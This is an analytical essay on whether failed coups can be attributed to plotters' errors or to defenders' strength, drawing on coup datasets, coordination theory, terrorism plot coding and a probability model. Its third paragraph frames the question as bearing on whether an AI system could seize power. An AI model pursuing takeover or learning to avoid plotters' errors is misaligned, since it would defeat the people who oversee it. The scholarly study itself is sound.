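# Attributing coup failure to plotter error or to the strength of the defender

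## What a failed coup is and what the datasets record

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of a state's elite to remove the person who governs it. Roughly half of the attempts since the Second World War have failed, and observers tend to attribute a failure either to the plotters' mistakes or to the government's strength. The kidnapping of Haiti's president, Lieutenant General Prosper Avril, on 2 April 1989 fits both explanations. The four officers who seized Avril offered his office to a general who refused it, so the collapse of the attempt can be blamed on their blunder. It can also be credited to Avril's presidential guard, which freed him at the airport from which the rebels meant to deport him and escorted him back to the National Palace.

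Both sentences are true, and both draw on the same short account in the data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*. The facts of that morning do not settle whether a willing successor would have saved the coup once the guards had their president back, or whether the refusal would have mattered if the guards had stayed in barracks. The question is whether anyone can sort failed coups into those that the plotters brought on themselves and those that the defender inflicted, and how far such a classification can be relied on.

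Some writers on artificial intelligence use the failures of human coup plotters to judge whether an AI system could seize power. They draw opposite conclusions from plotter error, which is reassuring if AI systems would also err often but alarming if they would avoid the mistakes that human plotters made. Both conclusions depend on roughly how many coups failed through error, so it matters what the existing records contain.

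### Attempt, conspiracy, success

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) offers a workable definition of a coup attempt as an illegal, overt effort by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. This excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979, because a foreign army is not part of the Ugandan state. It also excludes a mutiny by Nepalese police against their officers over poor rations, because the police never challenged the prime minister. A coup attempt need not be violent, and most are bloodless.

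Powell and Thyne also count attempts by civilians inside the state, because members of a government often start a coup by themselves and the army decides later whether to back it. A list confined to military plotters would therefore lean towards successes. Their example is Mamadou Dia, prime minister of Senegal, whose attempt in 1962 failed, they write, because he could not win support throughout the military. The Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation, keeps a rival list that treats the crisis differently. Its *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall 2016) classes the events of December 1962 as a case in which a ruling executive subverted the constitutional order, and names Dia's opponent, President Léopold Sédar Senghor, as that executive. Any judgement about whether the plotter erred or the defender was strong therefore depends on which of the two men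 is treated as the plotter.

A conspiracy is a plot that the authorities discover, or the plotters abandon, before any overt action. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022), a statement by a research centre at the University of Illinois, classifies an event as an attempted coup if the plotters act against the target and fail, and as a conspiracy if the authorities thwart the plan before they act. Coders sometimes revise these classifications, as when the Cline Center reclassified events in Brazil in December 2022 from an attempted coup to a conspiracy.

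Scholars differ on whether, and for how long, plotters must hold power for a coup to count as successful. Powell and Thyne call an attempt successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least a month. The Cline Center's definition requires only that somebody seize or remove the target's authority, with no minimum duration. The leaders of the 1991 Soviet coup, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, meet neither the seven-day nor the one-month requirement. A junta that captured the capital and fell on the tenth day would count as a success for Powell and Thyne but a failure for Marshall and Marshall.

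The choice of window also determines which mistakes count as causes of a coup's failure. Suppose the imaginary junta fell because it could not pay the garrisons. Under the one-month rule, the coup failed because of that error, but under the seven-day rule it had already succeeded, and the error explains only the fall of a short-lived government.

Powell and Thyne concede that their one-week threshold is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered an older test, from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, under which a coup succeeds if it installs a government of the conspirators' own choosing. That is closer to what most people mean by success, but the coder has to know what the conspirators wanted, and coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy and freedom. After the Mauritanian coup of 2005, for example, the leaders held elections and barred members of the military from running, so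 it is hard to say whether they succeeded by O'Kane's test. The one-week rule is easier to apply, but the coder has to wait. When Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their data, they marked the entry as tentative and promised to code the outcome within a week.

### Two success rates from one dataset

The largest dataset is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*. Version 2.2.2 covers 1945 to early 2026 and lists 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. The success rate depends on whether plots that were never carried out count as failures.

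Among events in which the plotters acted: 472 / (472 + 408) = 472 / 880 ≈ 54%.

Among all events, conspiracies included: 472 / 1,161 ≈ 41%.

Powell and Thyne, who exclude conspiracies, found 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. That is close to the first figure, but the two datasets cover somewhat different events. Unlike Powell and Thyne, the Cline Center includes coups by people outside the government and self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers that belong to other branches.

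The thirteen-point difference between 54% and 41% matters for the study of causes because many of the leaks occur in conspiracies. A leak means that the defender learns of the plot before the plotters act. When a leak comes early enough, the police arrest the plotters at home and no attempt takes place. Data on attempts alone therefore include only leaks that came too late to prevent the action, or that the plotters did not notice or chose to ignore. An estimate of how often leaks were to blame, based on the 408 attempted coups, will probably be too low. Data on attempts also miss part of the defender's strength, since the more plots a security service breaks up beforehand, the fewer failed attempts there are to its credit.

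Powell and Thyne had good reasons to leave out plots. Plots are hard to code reliably because large news organisations often ignore them. Governments also have a motive to invent them. Powell and Thyne quote Harvey Kebschull, a scholar of failed coups, who observed that a regime may do so to justify emergency rule or the suppression of some group. In October 2000, for instance, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can say whether they would have attempted a coup. Powell and Thyne merged fourteen earlier datasets and checked the entries. About a fifth of the events they rejected, 167 in all, were rejected because nobody had made an overt attempt to take power.

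The 41% figure also has problems. Some of the 281 conspiracies may have been invented, though the Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event. And other plots, which their members dropped without the police hearing of them, are unlikely to appear in any dataset. Marshall and Marshall are confident that they have recorded every successful coup and claim good coverage of failed attempts, but they call their coverage of plots more questionable.

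The Cline Center's revisions show how uncertain this part of the record is. Version 2.1.3 listed 1,000 events through the end of 2023: 443 realized coups, 352 attempts and 205 conspiracies. By version 2.2.2, realized coups had grown by 7%, attempts by 16% and conspiracies by 37%. New plots in 2024 and 2025 account for only part of the increase. Of the 161 events added, researchers found 113 in other scholars' lists, including 66 that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The success rate among all events fell from 44% to 41%, largely because researchers had searched the past more thoroughly. Nobody knows how much further it would fall with more searching. If the dataset still missed as many conspiracies as it now includes (an assumption made only for illustration), the rate would be 472 / 1,442, or 33%.

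### Whether anyone codes the cause

None of these datasets seems to include a count of failures by cause. For the Center for Systemic Peace, Marshall and Marshall record each event's country, date, coup leader and number of deaths, and whether a successful coup brought a sharp turn towards autocracy or a collapse of central authority. They also assign each event one of four results: successful, attempted, plotted or alleged. They have no variable for why an attempt failed. Powell and Thyne publish a list by country in which 2 stands for a successful coup and 1 for a failed one, and the coding procedure in their article assigns no cause to the failures.

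The *Cline Center Coup d'État Project Dataset* (Peyton, Bajjalieh, Shalmon and colleagues, 2023) records more about each event, including the type of actor who started the coup. Version 2.1.2 has 22 variables, according to the documentation of a software package that includes it. Besides the date and outcome, they record whether the event was a military coup, a foreign-backed one, a self-coup, a popular revolt or a counter-coup, and what happened to the deposed executive, such as death, jail or exile. None of the 22 gives a reason for failure. The closest is foreign backing, which covers help to the plotters but not to the government. The current version has 29 variables.

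Scholars who found these lists too thin have mostly added detail about the plotters. In *Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced the Colpus dataset because, they argued, no global dataset captured who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and how they were related to the ruling regime. These details are useful for studying failure, since a colonel inside the regime and a sergeant outside it face different odds, but they don't explain why a particular coup succeeded or failed.

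*Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* comes closer to the kind of judgement needed to attribute failure to a cause. Its appendix divides failed coups by what success would have brought. A "reshuffling" coup would have replaced the leader and kept the regime, while a "regime change" coup would have ended both. To classify an event, the coders had to imagine that the attempt had succeeded. They acknowledge that this assessment is subjective, and they wrote out the facts and their rationale for each case so that others could disagree. Causes of failure could in principle be coded the same way, but the coders considered a different counterfactual. They list the kidnapping of Avril as a failed reshuffling coup, and their description gives the refusal and the rescue side by side.

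The causes of failure therefore appear in the written descriptions of coups. Powell and Thyne explain Dia's failure in half a sentence. The appendix reports that three Haitian coast guard ships shelled the palace in Port-au-Prince in April 1970 and sailed for the American base at Guantánamo after failing to set off a wider rebellion. Explanations like these may well be right, but the writers gave them in passing, without a common rule for what counts as an error by the plotters, a leak, or opposition from the government and its supporters. A tally of these explanations would depend on what each writer thought worth mentioning.

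Coup datasets also include some failures that had no coup plotter to blame. *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (Powell, Smith and Chacha 2019) re-examined the cases behind an earlier finding and concluded that one of them, a failed coup in Madagascar in July 1992, was probably in the data because of mistaken early reports. Later reports suggested that people outside the state had carried it out. The appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* separately marks attempts that the leader may have staged. Coders apply this mark when the leader is the only source of evidence and his opponents accuse him of arranging the attempt to get rid of rivals. Staged coups always fail, so their failure is not evidence of how competent plotters are.

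Causes of failure may be hard to code reliably. When the Cline Center overhauled its data in 2020, it dropped certain variables that fell below its threshold for inter-coder reliability, the degree to which people who read the same sources independently assign the same code. The Center's release notes do not name the variables, so it is unclear whether causes of failure were among them. But a variable for cause would have to pass the same kind of test. Two people independently reading the same account of the Haitian kidnapping would have to agree on whether the general's refusal or the president's guards had ended it.

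## Telling plotter error, leaks and coordination failure apart from opposition

Two such readers can agree only if they mean the same thing by an error. The literature on coups is of little help. Few scholars have studied failed coups for their own sake, though Harvey Kebschull did so in *Operation "Just Missed"* (1994). In a chapter of *The Soviet Union and the Third World*, Laqueur (1984) surveyed 216 coups between 1969 and 1983, of which 83 succeeded and 133 failed. The chapter's title mentions the causes of success and failure, but its longer entries have headings only for the operation, the plotters' motives, the foreign dimension and the effects at home. Judgments of credit and blame still appear in the descriptions, so the descriptions are good tests for a set of definitions.

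Most explanations of a failed coup fall under plotter error, a leak, coordination failure or opposition. These categories overlap because plotter error and opposition refer to the side whose conduct mattered, while leaks and coordination failures are events that either side may have caused.

### Plotter error

A plotter error is a choice or act worse than an alternative open to the plotters, judged by what they could know at the time. A failed coup is therefore not proof of error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colonel has a 60% chance of success if he moves tonight and a 40% chance if he waits a week. Moving tonight is a reasonable gamble even if he loses, and waiting is an error even if he wins. Bad luck covers events that the plotters could neither foresee nor sensibly guard against, such as a storm that grounds their helicopters on a night with a clear forecast. A coder has to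 distinguish errors, reasonable gambles and bad luck while already knowing the outcome, and that knowledge makes failed gambles look like mistakes.

One case in Laqueur's survey looks like plotter error by any standard. In December 1975 junior tank officers in Dhaka, who had led a successful coup that August, turned on General Ziaur Rahman, the new strongman of Bangladesh. Some of them drove their tanks all over the city without finding the palace. They had surrounded the presidential palace four months earlier, so they could surely have found out the way. But Laqueur gives another reason the coup failed, which is that Zia apparently talked the officers out of it. Their units went back to a depot a hundred miles away. Zia might have persuaded them even if they had reached him, so their error may have made no difference.

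A later attempt in Dhaka is harder to judge. In the autumn of 1977 a few hundred leftist soldiers tried to seize the radio stations and the airport, and were beaten within an hour. They had chosen a moment when a hijacking at the airport was occupying the whole government's attention. The timing seems a reasonable gamble, but the airport seems a much worse target if troops had already gathered there. The survey does not record whether they had, or whether the rebels could have known.

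Applying the definition also means considering what else the plotters could have done. On 30 April 2019 (Stratfor, *Why Do Coups Fail?*, 2019), the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó called for a military uprising against President Nicolás Maduro. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh listed Guaidó's mistakes. Guaidó announced the uprising on Twitter at about five in the morning, although no commander would want state intelligence to see him following Guaidó's account. He also appeared with low-ranking soldiers behind him, whereas such broadcasts usually feature a general.

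The lack of a general in Guaidó's broadcast was an error only if one was willing to stand beside him. If none was, he could not have made a better broadcast, and any mistake lay in going ahead at all. The general's absence would then suggest a shortage of support in the army, which is a different category from plotter error. Singh thought that Maduro had performed poorly too, since he waited twelve hours to appear on television. A coder who looked only for mistakes would find them on both sides and would still not know why Maduro won, even if his were fewer or smaller.

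### Leaks

A leak, in which the defender learns of the plot in advance, usually depends on both sides. Someone on the plotters' side has to let the information out, and someone on the defender's side has to notice it, believe it and act on it.

The best evidence on how plots leak comes from terrorism, where court records often show what the police knew. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, collected 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and 2010. He argued that in most cases agencies had obtained precise information about what a particular group was planning, often through ordinary police work or domestic intelligence, rather than piecing together scattered clues, as is commonly believed. A leak through an informant is hard to attribute to either plotter error or the defender's strength, because the plotter may have been careless in confiding in him, but the police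 also needed some competence to recruit him or be ready to listen to him.

To attribute the leak to one side, a coder would have to ask whether more careful plotters would have escaped this security service, and whether these plotters would have escaped a less capable one. If both answers are yes, the leak required both a careless plotter and a capable service, and cannot be attributed to either alone. Accounts of coups seldom contain enough detail to answer either question. Laqueur's survey reports that in March 1980 the Pakistani authorities arrested a retired general, Tajammal Hussain, and a few other officers for planning a coup, and adds that little more is known. Somebody may have talked, or the army may have been watching the general for months.

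Fear of a leak can also weaken a plot when no leak occurs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurrection in Panama*, the attempt against Manuel Noriega in October 1989 appears to have begun with only four officers. Noriega had helped to suppress a coup in 1969 and had since defeated several attempts against himself, so each extra recruit was another person who might inform. Four may have been as many as the plotters dared to trust. If so, a coder who treated the small number as plotter error would overlook how Noriega's control of the officer corps had limited their recruitment before he discovered anything.

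### Coordination failure

Even a large plot needs support from people outside it. Garrison commanders, for example, have to decide whether to join, resist or wait when they hear the first broadcast. In a coordination failure, people whose support the plotters needed stay out because they doubt that enough others will join.

Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) gives the fullest account of this. He compiled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. His case studies cover seven episodes in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and the Soviet coup of 1991. He compared his theory with two others.

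The older view treats a coup as a battle. Its best-known statement is Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d'État*, published in 1968. According to Kirkus Reviews, the book draws its examples from more than 300 attempts in 70 countries. Luttwak named some conditions that make a state vulnerable, such as centralised government and political participation confined to a few, but much of the book concerns technique. He stressed secrecy, speed and accurate intelligence, and assumed that the more competent side would probably win. Coders who follow Luttwak will find errors in most failures because they have learned to look for tactics.

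*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) summarises Singh's objection that the two sides in a coup do not fight like enemies at war. Both want to govern the country and neither wants to wreck it, so they hold back their full force. When events turn against them, they tend to surrender or run.

Another view is that a coup is a violent election in which officers back the side whose cause they prefer. A historian of Nazi Germany told Orbach that the attempt to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944 was a last election among the generals, nearly all of whom voted for Hitler. On this view, a failed coup shows that the government was popular with the people who had guns. Singh rejected this view largely because of his interviews in Ghana with officers from both sides of several coups. Most said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, and that self-interest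 and responsibility for their soldiers had pushed them towards whichever side looked more likely to win.

Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* quotes this line from his book. A little algebra shows how the three views are related. Suppose an officer believes the coup will win with probability *p*. In this invented example, his payoff is +1 if he is on the winning side and −1 if he is on the losing side, plus a bonus *b* for staying loyal if he prefers the government.

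Joining the coup is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

Staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* + *b* = 1 − 2*p* + *b*.

He joins if the former exceeds the latter, that is, if *p* > 1/2 + *b*/4.

An officer with no political preference has a *b* of zero and joins whenever he thinks the coup is more likely than not to succeed. If *b* is 0.4, he joins only if he thinks the probability of success is above 60%. If *b* is above 2, he stays loyal even to a government he is sure will fall. In the election view, *b* is large, but Singh's interviews suggest that it is usually small. In the battle view, *p* depends on the troops and tactics of the two sides. Singh claims that *p* depends above all on what each officer thinks the others will do, so a belief in victory can bring victory about.

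Causes are hard to assign because a low *p* can have several origins. Imagine a capital with ten garrison commanders, none of whom cares who governs. In one version, the government is weak and would fall if three of them joined the plotters, but each commander expects the other nine to stay in barracks, so he stays too. In another, the commanders stay in barracks because they know the presidential guard could defeat all ten together. The weak government survives because the commanders fail to coordinate, and the strong one survives because of its guard. A record of which units moved would be the same in both cases, since none did.

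Interviews are of limited help, since a commander from either capital could truthfully say that he stayed out because he expected the government to win. To tell the two cases apart, an interviewer would have to ask whether he would have joined if he had known that all the others would. Only the commander facing the weak government would say yes. Most real governments lie between these extremes. If the plotters need seven garrisons where they once needed three, each commander has better reason to doubt that enough will join. The government's strength then defeats the coup by making coordination fail, so a coder who counts only one of the two wrongly treats them as separate causes.

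The same difficulty affects Singh's statistics. He found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, which he attributed to generals' ability to persuade others that the outcome is settled. Australian Outlook's reviewer pointed out that higher rank may also bring more hard power. If generals succeed because they command more troops, the finding supports Luttwak's theory at least as well as Singh's.

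Singh argued that the 1967 coup attempt in Ghana came close to success because the conspirators controlled the flow of information and left senior officers too uncertain to oppose them. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, noted that the coup failed when the plotters met mid-level officers loyal to the government, who arrested them. This suggested to her that loyalty had mattered more than messaging. Both accounts may be accurate, since Singh was explaining the plotters' early progress and Rabinowitz their eventual defeat.

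The order of events sometimes shows who caused the doubt. According to Singh, Hugo Chávez's attempt to overthrow President Carlos Andrés Pérez of Venezuela had wide support but failed because the plotters broadcast a garbled message. If so, the plotters caused their own coordination failure. In Moscow in 1991, the defenders caused the doubt. The junta had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his supporters spread the story that its officers and soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The junta became almost certain that its troops would disobey, and called off its attack on the parliament at the last moment. This could count as opposition, because Yeltsin's campaign worked, or as plotter error, because the junta gave up while it was stronger. But if its troops really would have disobeyed, giving up was not obviously a mistake.

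Orbach's account of Tokyo in February 1936 shows the change in expectations even more clearly. More than a thousand soldiers under junior officers murdered several leaders and occupied much of the city centre. The army's senior command was divided, and in the first hours some undecided officers began to think the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the rising, and the rebels lost their support in the high command. Orbach uses the case against Singh's view that ideology and civilians matter little, since the order carried such weight only because officers regarded the emperor as divine. The case is also hard to put under a single label, because the senior officers' withdrawal was a coordination failure, the emperor's order was opposition, and the reverence that made the order effective was a strength the defender had long before anyone plotted.

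### Opposition

Opposition is action that stops the attempt, whether by the government, its forces, the public or outsiders. Defender strength is a standing capacity that may deter people without being used. If a guard regiment fires on the rebels, that is opposition. If the same regiment stays in its barracks and nearby commanders decide not to fight it, the government has benefited from strength alone.

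Some cases are fairly clear. Laqueur's survey attributes the defeat of a mercenary invasion of the Seychelles in 1981 to a security force that the president had built up with Tanzanian help and that outmatched the attackers, if only through superior numbers. But the attackers were foreigners, so the invasion was not a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition. Attempts from inside a state tend to be less clear, because the plotters hope to recruit the defender's forces.

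The assassination of Ziaur Rahman in May 1981 shows how coordination failure can be mistaken for opposition. General Manzoor's men killed him in Chittagong, and their revolt then collapsed. Laqueur's survey credits the acting president, Abdus Sattar, who arranged a show of unity among all the parties, and the "overwhelmingly loyal" armed forces. Sattar acted, so his part counts as opposition. Some loyal units pursued the rebels, but many others may have contributed only by not joining them. The word "loyal" covers those units whether their officers preferred the government, doubted that others would follow Manzoor, or judged that he would lose whatever they did.

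Coders may also overlook opposition from outside the army. ICNC's *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), a monograph from a centre that studies nonviolent conflict, argues that most writing on coups ignores civil society and concentrates on palace intrigue and elites. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels occupied a major television station and announced that they had taken power, which is much what plotters should do according to Singh's theory. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whom they had failed to kill, spoke to the nation through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. Orbach credits this civilian resistance with a large part in the defeat. Singh's book, published two years before the coup, gave street protest very little weight.

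Erdoğan's survival is also hard to attribute. The plotters may have bungled his capture, which is an obvious possibility, or his guards may have protected him well. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, observes that scholars still lack a good understanding of how leaders avoid capture during coups. Until they have one, the failure to capture him does not show which side was responsible.

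### Failed and foiled plots

Terrorism researchers have gone further than coup scholars in coding causes of this kind. Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson examined 121 jihadist plots against the United States between 1993 and 2017 for *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), a brief from START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. They coded a plot as "failed" if it was unsuccessful for an internal reason, either a mechanical mistake or a change of intention, and as "foiled" if the police, relatives, members of the public or anyone else intervened to stop it. A plot could carry both codes, and could also be partly successful.

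The "failed" code is broader than plotter error because it also covers plotters who changed their minds. Dahl's earlier study of 176 plots had separate categories for attempts that failed in execution and plots that the terrorists called off. It also had a category for cases in which the cause was unknown or the sources disagreed about it. Any honest coding of coups would need to use that category often.

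START reports that 82% of the 121 plots were wholly or partly foiled. Sixteen involved some internal failure. Of these, six failed completely, three had elements of success and seven were also foiled. With the brief's figures for success, the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| Codes assigned to the plot | Number of plots |
|---|---|
| Foiled only | 83 |
| Failed only | 6 |
| Failed and foiled | 7 |
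| Successful only | 15 |
| Successful and foiled | 7 |
| Successful and failed | 1 |
| Successful, failed and foiled | 2 |
| Total | 121 |

The foiled rows add up to 99 plots, or 82%. Of the 96 plots with no element of success, 89 carry a single code, but nearly all of those are foiled plots. Plots with an internal failure are harder to sort. Nine of the 16 also involved an intervention, so the coders could not attribute them to the plotters alone. Researchers who use broader categories lose this information. *American jihadi terrorism* (2016), for example, groups failed and foiled attacks together as unsuccessful plots.

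Police stings make the large number of foiled plots difficult to interpret. The authorities learned of 61 plots when the would-be attackers first communicated their intent. They halted 13 at that stage and another 21 while the plotters were trying to acquire weapons or other means. They let 12 run to the last step, and in most of these undercover officers had supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to use or collect them. Such plots count as foiled under the project's rules, but nobody knows whether a man who tried to set off the FBI's dummy bomb could have built a real one. START acknowledges the criticism that such operations may amount to entrapment.

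A sting therefore hides whether the plotter was incompetent, because the device he is given could not have worked for anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 17 of the 83 plots coded as foiled would have collapsed without police intervention. The number of plots doomed by internal causes would then rise from 6 to 23, or from 6% to 24% of the 96 that achieved nothing. Accepting a bomb from a stranger may also be a plotter error, which the "foiled" code does not record.

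Leaks also foiled many of the plots. START's percentages for the main way a plot was foiled correspond to 94 cases. Surveillance accounts for 36.2%, informants for 28.7%, and tip-offs from the community or family for another 17%. Intervention in the field stopped only 12.8%. People who acted without guidance or accomplices were harder to catch, because they had told nobody who could inform on them. Of those classed as lone wolves or possible lone wolves, 63.2% had some success, compared with 25 of the 121 plots overall (about 21%).

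Someone planning a coup, who has to win over other people at some point, doesn't have that advantage. Two thirds of the American plots involved a single person, who had no one to coordinate with. Coordination failure, the category hardest to separate from defender strength, therefore barely arises in these data. Coups would be harder to code than the terrorist plots, even with equally good records.

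Dahl also notes that because he examined only unsuccessful plots, he could not tell whether informants and tip-offs were equally common in attacks that went ahead. Similarly, a list of errors taken only from failed coups cannot show whether those errors were equally common in successful ones. Sources can even disagree about whether an attempt failed. On Christmas Day 2009, a man tried to bring down an airliner with a device that went off but killed nobody. The US National Counterterrorism Center recorded this as an attack, whereas Dahl counted it as a failure.

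### How far two coders might agree

The START team developed a detailed coding framework and tested its reliability early in the project, but START's summary includes no agreement figure from that test. The figure would be useful because the Cline Center dropped variables from its coup data when coders could not agree on them well enough.

In a hypothetical test, two coders read accounts of the same 100 failed coups and must label each one either "error" or "opposition".

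| | Second coder: error | Second coder: opposition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: error | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| First coder: opposition | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 cases, or 75%, which sounds respectable. But both of them say "error" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. The expected agreement by chance is:

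(0.75 × 0.70) + (0.25 × 0.30) = 0.525 + 0.075 = 0.60.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of reliability, compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

κ = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.

The coders' kappa is 0.375, which means they achieved 37.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Most of their disagreements involve the opposition label, which at least one coder chose in 40 cases but both chose in only 15. A higher kappa would not show that the coders were right, because two people who read the same slanted account can make the same mistake.

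The totals hide most of the coders' disagreement about individual cases. The first coder would report that plotter error caused 75% of the failures, and the second would report 70%. But they agree on error in just 60 of the 100 cases, and at least one of them sees it in 85. A reader who saw only the totals would think the question was more settled than it is.

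## How the defender's strength decides which errors are fatal

Two coders could agree on every case (a kappa of 1) and still miss most of what the defender contributed, because each account they read describes one plot against one government. An account may mention the mistake that ended the plot, but it cannot show that the same mistake would have been harmless against a weaker government. A simple model gives an idea of how much of the defender's contribution coders can miss this way.

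### Counting slips

A slip is any departure from the plan, such as a truck arriving late, an officer sleeping through the call, or a telephone line still working when it should be dead. Some slips are plotter errors and others are bad luck. Suppose that plots make *m* slips on average, and that the number in any one plot follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Each slip has a probability *q* of being fatal, meaning it ends the attempt. A strong defender makes *q* higher, because its guards are alert and more likely to notice the late truck, and it has loyal troops to send after it. The plot succeeds if none of its slips is fatal.

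The probability of exactly *n* slips is e^(−*m*) *m*^*n* / *n*!, and the probability of surviving all of them is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible *n* gives the chance of success:

P(success) = Σ [e^(−*m*) *m*^*n* / *n*!] (1 − *q*)^*n* = e^(−*m*) × e^(*m*(1 − *q*)) = e^(−*mq*).

The product *mq* is the average number of fatal slips per plot. In this invented example, the plotters in both countries are equally careful and only the defender differs.

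| | Weak defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of slips, *m* | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a slip is fatal, *q* | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Average number of fatal slips, *mq* | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of success, e^(−*mq*) | 82% | 14% |

If a hundred groups of plotters attacked each government, about 18 would fail against the weak one and 86 against the strong one. All 104 failures would involve a fatal slip, so a coder who traced each one to its immediate cause without separating errors from bad luck would attribute them all to plotter error. Yet the strong government would suffer about 68 fewer successful coups than the weak one, and the plotters' conduct explains none of that difference.

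*m* and *q* have the same kind of effect in the formula. Plotters facing the strong government could have raised their chance to 82% by making one slip instead of ten, so greater care would also have saved most of the failed plots. How to divide the blame when either greater care or a weaker government would have been enough is a separate problem.

The coder would also learn little from counting slips. Against the strong government, successful plots average eight slips, all harmless, and failed plots average about 10.3.

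### What changes when the assumptions go

The model assumes that slips are independent, that plotters cannot recover from a fatal one, and that the defender does not affect how many slips the plotters make. It also assumes that a plot with no fatal slip always succeeds. Real coups violate all of these assumptions, and some violations matter more than others.

Slips would not be independent if some plotters were generally more careless than others. Suppose half the plots average two slips and the other half 18, so the overall average is still ten.

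| | Weak defender | Strong defender |
|---|---|---|
| Careful plots (*m* = 2) | 96% succeed | 67% succeed |
| Careless plots (*m* = 18) | 70% succeed | 3% succeed |
| All plots | 83% succeed | 35% succeed |

The gap between the two governments shrinks from 68 percentage points to 48. The gap between careful and careless plotters is 26 points against the weak government and 64 against the strong one. Someone who studied only the strong government would conclude that carelessness ruins coups, which is true there, but most careless plots against the weak government succeed. Slips can also make one another worse, as when the first wakes the guard and raises *q* for the rest.

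If the plotters can repair a share *r* of the slips that would otherwise be fatal, their chance of success rises to e^(−*mq*(1 − *r*)). With *r* at one half, it is 90% against the weak defender and 37% against the strong one. But a strong defender leaves less time for repairs. If plotters could repair 80% of slips against the weak defender and only 10% against the strong one, the chances would be 96% and 17%, a wider gap than before.

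A strong enough defender can also beat a plot that goes exactly as planned. Suppose the strong government defeats 30% of the plots that have no fatal slip. The chance of success then falls from 14% to 9%, but 96% of the failures still contain a fatal slip, because few plots avoid one. Nearly all the government's victories will therefore seem to result from the plotters' mistakes, even though it can also defeat well-executed plots.

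The assumption that the defender has no influence on *m* is probably the least realistic. Fear of informers, which may have kept the Panamanian plot small, also rules out rehearsals, and the threat of arrest makes plotters hurry. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi, 2024), a working paper from the University of Essex, gives the example of Idi Amin, who overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his command. Amin won, but other plotters whose enemy forces them to act early will make mistakes they could have avoided with another month. If haste raised the average from 10 slips to 15, the chance of success against the strong defender would drop from 14% to 5%. The coder would see muddled orders and missing units, and be even more confident that the plotters' errors caused the failure.

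The effect can also go the other way, since plotters who fear their opponent may prepare more thoroughly. If plotters facing the strong government made only five slips, they would have a 37% chance of success. Comparing success rates across governments would then understate the defender's strength, because the plotters' extra care offsets part of it.

### Whether defenders matter on average

The model uses invented numbers, so it shows only what could happen. To find out whether defenders matter in practice, researchers can compare how often coups succeed against governments with and without a particular defence, without having to decide why any single coup failed.

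Researchers have studied counterbalancing more than any other defence. A ruler who counterbalances builds up armed forces outside the military's chain of command, such as a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia. The political scientist Erica De Bruin compiled data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. De Bruin (2021) explained in *6+1 Questions* that many earlier studies had concentrated on rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to know whether counterbalancing had kept them there. She looked at failures as well as successes, and reported in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed.

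It might do so in two ways, which correspond to the two quantities in the model. Rival forces could make a coup harder to organise, which would raise *m*. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, expected counterbalancing to work this way, by making it harder for soldiers to coordinate. Army commanders meet regularly without arousing suspicion, but commanders of separate forces rarely meet, so plotters may have to announce support that they have not been able to confirm. The plotters in Haiti seem to have made this kind of error with the general who refused Avril's office, though nobody has shown that asking him beforehand was too dangerous.

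Alternatively, counterbalancing could raise *q* by ensuring that somebody fights back. Members of a presidential guard have reason to expect that a new regime will disband or demote them. In the officer's calculation given earlier, they have a large bonus *b* for staying loyal, so they may resist even when they think the coup will probably win. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve failed and four successful. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her 2020 book, the threat of resistance was much more prominent in these cases than coordination problems. If so, the main effect of counterbalancing is to make the plotters' slips more dangerous, as in the basic model. Sixteen cases are enough to show that the mechanism exists, but they are weak evidence of how often it decides the outcome.

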